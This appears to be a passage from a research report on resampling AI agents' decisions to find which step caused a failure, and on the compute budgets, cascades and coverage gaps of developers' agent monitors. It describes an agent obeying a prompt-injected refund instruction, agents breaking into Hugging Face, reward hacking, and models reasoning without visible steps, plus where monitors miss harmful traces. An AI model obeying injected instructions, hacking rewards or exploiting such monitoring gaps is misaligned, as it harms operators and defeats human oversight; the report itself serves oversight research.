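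Newer benchmarks use failures whose cause is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels much more trustworthy, although an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent made itself.

Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at each step and lets the run continue. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. Suppose a support agent reads a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the decision often prevents the refund, but resampling the confirmation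 can't, because the refund has already been issued.

The rule found the right step in a small artificial example with a known answer. With more rollouts, though, it can detect smaller effects, so it may pick a later step. It also can't divide responsibility between two mistakes that cause a failure only together. To handle such cases, Shah adds a second calculation that averages each step's effect over many combinations of fixed and resampled steps, which takes still more rollouts.

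In the example with 50 calls, running 20 continuations from every call would have an overhead ratio of 510 and cost about $1,200. Canale and Soulis avoid most of that by testing a single guess. A language model reads the failed run, names one step and proposes a different action for it. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before that step and run five continuations with the new action and five with the original one:

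causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second batch is a control. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and kept the agent's own action, 27.7 percent of the continuations still succeeded. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistakenly credit those successes to a useless diagnosis.

Across 62 failures, causal repair ranged from 32.3 percentage points for the weakest of 13 models to 51.3 for the best, Grok 4.7. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Repair averaged only 13.4 points when the failed run had at least three kinds of error, which suggests that some failures have no single decisive step.

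A repair can also succeed without correcting the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can lead to success. Finding either step is enough for an operator who wants to limit the damage, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5.

Testing a guess takes little compute. The failed runs averaged 66 steps, but most guesses were late in the run, so a continuation took about six steps across the study. Ten continuations therefore add about as many agent steps as the original run. However, five continuations give only a rough success rate. In one run, keeping the agent's own action led to three successes out of five from step 42 and one out of five from step 43, a difference that could be real or due to chance.

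A model that can find a mistake afterwards may not be able to stop it as it happens. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished failures and 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It often intervened early to make the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant gap.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on web tasks in multi-agent systems. Its software, SymTrace, restarts the system instead of saving a snapshot. It answers each request with the logged result as long as the request matches the log, then switches to live execution at the chosen step. The models don't have to regenerate any text from before that step, but someone still has to reset any website the agents have changed.

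Replaying the log reproduced the original failure in 80.8 percent of runs, compared with 68.0 percent for starting again from the beginning, even though the model's temperature was zero in both cases. One targeted correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 percent of 536 failures. None of the three methods that restarted the whole task repaired more than 6.9 percent, even with three attempts. These rates are far below those in Canale and Soulis's back office. The tasks and agents differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to assume that replay will work as well on real websites as in a simulated shop.

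### Letting a teacher model guess

In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) used guesses of this kind to produce training data. Their agent had learned to search for text and rarely used the image tools they added later. A stronger teacher model read each failed run and picked the round where a different decision seemed most likely to help. It then wrote a new thought and action for that round, seeing only what the agent had seen up to that point, and the agent continued from there.

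On 100 failed text searches, the new decisions raised the success rate from 4 percent to 6 or 9 percent, depending on the teacher. On 100 failed image searches, they raised it from 11 percent to 17 or 23 percent. With samples this small, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The teacher's choice of round seemed to matter. In a separate test, letting the teacher choose the round recovered more runs than choosing a random round or the first or last error.

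Before training on a guess, Liu and colleagues checked it with three rollouts and kept it if at least one succeeded. About 34 percent of guesses passed. The check had no control, and at the unaided success rates of 4 and 11 percent, up to 12 and 30 percent of runs would succeed at least once in three attempts without any help. A second model then judged whether the new decision had contributed to the success, but it rejected few guesses, leaving 32 percent. This filtering may be good enough for training data, where a wrong guess wastes a little compute, but it is weak evidence that the teacher found the decisive step in any particular run.

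Combining the teacher's guess with Canale and Soulis's placebo would give an investigator a much better test. In the example with 50 calls, a teacher could read the whole run for about $1, and ten continuations from call 26 would cost another $12. Together, that is about 1 percent of the cost of 20 continuations from every call. If the guess fails, the investigator learns only that this particular correction didn't help.

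### Who can run the rollouts

Outside customers can already replay an agent from a chosen action. Canale and Soulis did all their work through a commercial gateway to hosted models. They put a replacement action into the agent's message history and let the agent continue. Their agents ran with reasoning turned off, so there was no reasoning trace to cut and resample.

Customers often can't resample from the middle of the reasoning, because providers withhold the full trace or don't let them continue from a chosen prefix. They can still sample the next action, with new reasoning each time. This shows how often the agent would delete the folder, but not which sentence in the reasoning led it to do so. Exact replay may also be impossible. Shah points out that hosted models' outputs can vary even at temperature zero, and that some models don't accept a temperature setting.

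The developer can resample from any sentence but often lacks the agent's environment, because the files, mailboxes and databases that a customer's agent works with usually belong to the customer. The developer could still sample the agent's next action, but would need a copy of the customer's systems to run full continuations.

A developer that uses its own agents for its own work has access to both the agents' reasoning and the environment they act in, and so does a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. These organizations are in the best position to resample an agent from any sentence of its reasoning and follow the consequences to the end of the task, or at least until the agent contacts someone outside the organization.

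## What monitors in use spend, and how much resampling would fit

Some developers already monitor the agents they use for their own work, by methods other than resampling. OpenAI has published an estimate of how much extra compute its monitoring uses. This is a rough guide to how much compute a developer will use for oversight, and so to how many rollouts it could run.

### Readers, probes and cascades

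The simplest kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents worked this way, with GPT-5.4 Thinking reading everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning.

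At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, so a monitor priced the same adds 20 percent to the cost of a trace by reading it once. If the monitor also writes 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning about a 4,208-token trace, the total added is 44 percent. A smaller model would cost less but would probably miss more.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, found that a weak monitor also gains more from extra compute when it can see the reasoning.

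A probe on the network's internal states takes far less compute than running a second model. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time.

A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on everything, and one that takes more only on what the first check flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in its highlights of research from January 2026, describes cascades from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using probes that read all of the network's layers and classify a request together with its response. Google DeepMind's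 screens for help with cyberattacks, and its probes read one middle layer and classify only the request.

Both systems try to catch customers who misuse a model, so their results say little about catching an agent that acts against its operator.

OpenAI built a cascade for that second problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that probes run at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more and more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behavior or unauthorized access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four layers that run before people respond: probes, a model-based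 reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

OpenAI estimated in August that all this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, about what a same-priced model would need to read every trace once. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to bill customers for it. OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, but it doesn't break the overall figure down by stage or publish the share of activity that reaches each stage. Those shares would show how much room there is for another compute-intensive stage.

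### Coverage and delay

OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which a model at least as capable as its Sol models uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The company previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that involved tools.

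*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on July 21. Rein and Kaufman work outside OpenAI, one for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and one of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the older system monitored.

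*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2 percent of internal traffic in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that ran through one of OpenAI's general programming interfaces on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was only 75 to 94 percent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of its coding tool's traffic and still leave out a good part of what its agents do elsewhere. The estimate describes the system as of July 21, before the August changes.

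OpenAI mostly uses delayed monitoring. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report on a case that took longer. The monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

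Rollouts would fit into delays of this length. An average rollout in the 4,208-token example takes 21 to 42 seconds, a search for the turning point takes 5 to 10 minutes, and a coding agent's continuation takes 4 to 6 minutes. If reviewers take an hour to work out whether an agent made an odd mistake or was intent on a harmful course, ten minutes of rollouts could save time. They would help less if the reviewers already understood the case and were waiting for someone to approve the shutdown.

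In its account of OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. A reviewer that takes minutes is already too slow to check most actions beforehand, and adding rollouts would make it slower.

### A budget for rollouts

In a cascade, the compute that a stage adds depends on how often it runs:

added compute = trigger rate × overhead ratio

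The trigger rate is the share of traces that reach the stage. A full analysis with 100 rollouts at every sentence has an overhead ratio of about 7,200 for a 4,208-token trace, so running it on one trace in 10,000 adds about 7,200/10,000, or 72 percent, to the total compute for all traces. Twenty rollouts from the middle of a trace are each about half as long as the trace, so their overhead ratio is about 10, and running them on 1 percent of traces adds about 10 percent.

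Suppose a developer adds 2 percent to its inference compute for rollouts, a tenth of OpenAI's estimate for monitoring as a whole. The table shows how many traces each kind of analysis could cover. The last row uses the earlier example, in which a coding agent makes 50 tool calls and the monitor samples one of them.

| Analysis | Overhead ratio | Added compute at 1 trace in 10,000 | Traces covered by a 2% budget |
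|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts at every sentence | 7,200 | 72% | 1 in 360,000 |
| 30 at every sentence, smoothed | 2,160 | 22% | 1 in 108,000 |
| Search with 50 per tested point | 375 | 3.8% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 5 at every sentence, smoothed | 360 | 3.6% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 20 rollouts from the midpoint | 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 500 |
| 20 samples of an agent's next action | 0.4 | 0.004% | 1 in 20 |

OpenAI's earlier monitor gives some idea of a realistic trigger rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own tests of the monitor. Outside those tests, no session triggered the highest severity level. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the moderate-alert rate was between one session in 20,000 and one in 90,000.

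At those rates, a full analysis of every moderate alert would add 8 to 36 percent to the compute, assuming traces of 4,208 tokens. Five smoothed rollouts per sentence would add 0.4 to 1.8 percent, which fits the budget. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard output price, 1,000 full analyses would cost about $1.2 million, and 1,000 with five smoothed rollouts per sentence about $61,000. That is about $61 per alert, which is not much for a company that already reviews every one of these alerts by hand.

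But coding sessions are usually much longer than a competition problem. With 64,000 tokens of reasoning per session, full analyses of the same alerts would add between 120 and 550 percent. A search for the turning point would add only 0.5 to 2.4 percent, because its overhead ratio hardly grows with length. These figures exclude the copy of the agent's environment that rollouts need when they go past an action.

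The formula also assumes that flagged traces have average length. They may well be longer, since an agent has more chances to do something alarming in a long session. The tokens in a full analysis grow with the square of the trace's length, so if flagged traces are four times the average length, analysing one in 10,000 adds about 1,150 percent instead of 72 percent.

The compute for rollouts could also be used to ask the agent follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when researchers ask such questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies. If a follow-up takes about as many tokens as the original trace, its overhead ratio is about 1, compared with about 10 for 20 midpoint rollouts. Hao and colleagues found that models often omit what influenced them when they explain themselves, so a reassuring reply shouldn't be enough to clear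 the agent. But if the agent admits to misbehavior, rollouts aren't needed to detect it, so it makes sense to ask first.

### What the first stage misses

If the first stage of a cascade doesn't flag a harmful trace, no later stage sees it. The share of harmful traces that a cascade catches is therefore

share caught = coverage × share flagged by stage 1 × share of those passed by stage 2 × …

Better rollouts in the final stage can't raise the share of harmful traces caught above the share that the earlier stages pass on. A developer can make the first stage more sensitive, but then more harmless traces trigger the compute-heavy final stage.

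Suppose a probe scores whole traces with an AUROC of 0.95, far better than the fork detectors that Merrill and Srivastava trained. Suppose also that its scores are normally distributed, harmful traces are rare, and every flagged trace gets 20 rollouts from its midpoint.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful traces flagged | Compute added by rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 29% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 75% | 50% |
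| 20% | 93% | 200% |

With a budget of 2 percent, the cascade would miss at least 71 percent of harmful traces, however informative the rollouts are.

A reviewer between the probe and the rollouts helps a great deal. Suppose the probe flags 5 percent of traces, and a model with the same prices as the agent reads each of them and writes 1,000 tokens. This adds 5 percent of 44 percent, or 2.2 percent. If the reviewer dismisses 24 of every 25 false alarms, 0.2 percent of traces go on to rollouts, which add another 2 percent, for a total of 4.2 percent in added compute. If the reviewer passes on 90 percent of the harmful traces it reads, 68 percent of all harmful traces reach the rollouts. With coverage of 85 percent, the middle of the range Cross reports, that share falls to 57 percent.

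The developer needs to measure what the early stages miss. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said its earlier monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but employees can only report what they notice. OpenAI's October account lists stronger tests, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

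Misses also add up when someone can keep trying. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, existing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tested. If attempts are independent and nobody blocks the attacker's account, a 1 percent success rate gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Rollouts at the end of the cascade would not reduce that chance.

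Running rollouts on randomly chosen unflagged traces is a poor way to find harmful ones that the probe missed. If 20 in a million unflagged traces are harmful, an auditor has to examine 50,000 on average to find one. Running 20 rollouts from the midpoint of each of those 50,000 traces takes as much compute as generating 500,000 new traces. Having a model read them instead takes about as much compute as generating 22,000, under the same assumptions as before, though the model may miss some of the same harmful traces as the probe.

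It's also risky to let rollouts overrule the earlier stages. If an agent takes a harmful action that it would take in only 5 percent of rollouts from the same prefix, 20 rollouts will all be harmless 36 percent of the time, even though the agent has already done the damage. Rollouts can show whether an action was a fluke, and before an ambiguous step they can show where it tends to lead. After the action, the record is better evidence of what happened. A developer could use rollouts to decide which alerts people look at first, without removing any alerts.

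### Uses with no deadline

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Audits and investigations can usually wait hours or days for an analysis to finish, and they cover far fewer traces than monitoring does.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much people will spend on a serious incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The team had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and spent roughly $400,000.

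That comes to about $308 per transcript. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, that would pay for a quarter of a full resampling analysis of one 4,208-token trace, or about 12 sets of 20 continuations in the coding example. A full analysis of a transcript with a million tokens of reasoning would take about 1.7 trillion tokens and cost $69 million. So even with a budget like METR's, investigators could resample only a few chosen points.

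Rollouts would be most useful there as a check on the AI readers. Hall and Thompson write that METR doubted whether the models were describing the other agents accurately. If a reader identifies a message as the one that persuaded an agent to join the attack, an investigator can restore the moment before the agent read it, run ten continuations with the message and ten without, and count how many join in each set. The result doesn't depend on the reader's honesty, although someone still has to classify the continuations correctly.

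That test would have been hard to run in full. The agents exchanged messages on a shared board, so a continuation would have needed replies from other agents. The environment also included another company's servers. An investigator could still have held the board's contents fixed and sampled each agent's next action.

METR also had the agents' raw reasoning, which ordinary customers lack. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies reveal, reports that as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left it out by default. A summary isn't enough for sentence-level resampling, because the model didn't generate its answer from the summary. Outside auditors therefore need special access from the developer, as METR had.

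Resampling fits most easily into testing before release, because the developer does that testing only once. Full analyses of 1,000 traces of 4,208 tokens each would take about 30 billion tokens, which is 0.3 percent of the tokens the model later writes in use if we assume that total is 10 trillion. The developer can also choose the situations, build environments for them that can be copied, and decide in advance which outcomes count as harmful.

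OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, along with monitoring of internal deployment. Rollouts would fit into such a simulation. The post also discusses evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. Starting rollouts from the prefix of a real trace helps because they begin in a real situation, but the model could still recognize the test later if a tool is poorly imitated.

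A classifier that uses little compute can also help choose which traces to study offline. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes LASER, a system that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation. A developer could choose traces for resampling the same way. Missing a case matters less here than in live monitoring, because the developer can return to the stored traces when it has a better classifier.

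### When models write down less of their reasoning

All of these uses become harder if the written reasoning has less to do with what the model does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from an AI system's behavior and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working properly. AISI has tracked the properties that support monitorability in its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

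One of these changes, models' ability to solve harder problems without writing any steps, bears directly on resampling. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested earlier, the figure was about 6 minutes.

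This ability may grow as developers improve pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, better pretrained models will have more of it, whether or not developers want it.

Other causes lie in later training, and developers have more control over them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several, such as training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade. The paper adds another, a reward that doesn't match what the developer intended, and describes first steps toward reducing the effect of such rewards.

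Shorter traces make resampling cheaper. If a trace shrinks from 144 sentences to 14 of the same length, the overhead ratio falls from 7,200 to 700, and a full analysis at Claude Fable 5.2's output price costs about $11 instead of $1,214. Resampling can also measure outcomes when an agent writes no reasoning at all. Twenty samples of its next action show roughly how often it would delete the folder, whether or not the agent is honest about its intentions.

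But there are fewer sentences to test. If the model decides before it writes anything, the outcome distribution stays the same from the first sentence to the last, and every sentence scores near zero. An overseer can infer that the cause of the decision is probably in the prompt or the network's internal states. But the task may also have been easy, or the model may restate the same idea whenever a rollout leaves it out.

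The overseer can then edit the prompt instead. The automated search by Karvonen and colleagues takes 150 to 450 complete responses per case, an overhead ratio close to that of five smoothed rollouts per sentence. This takes few tokens when the traces are short, but a person or an automated system has to guess which part of the prompt mattered, and an agent's context of 100,000 tokens contains many candidates.

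If models show less of their reasoning, developers should also use their monitoring compute differently. A monitor that reads the trace gains less from extra compute when the trace contains less information. Probes and samples of the next action don't need written reasoning, so they may become relatively more useful, though they give an overseer less of an explanation.

Resampling could also help measure the decline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats reasoning monitoring as a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. A developer could resample a fixed set of tasks with every new model and record how much the sentences in its reasoning change the outcomes. If that effect kept shrinking, it would be a sign that the text monitors read had less and less influence on what the model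 does.

Repeating Bogdan and colleagues' analysis of 20 traces would cost about $24,000 per model at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. The hard part would be comparing successive models fairly. A sentence can only change an outcome that is still uncertain, and a stronger model will succeed on every attempt at more of the old tasks. The developer would have to find new tasks that each model solves about as often as its predecessor solved the old ones, but the change in tasks might itself alter how much the sentences matter.
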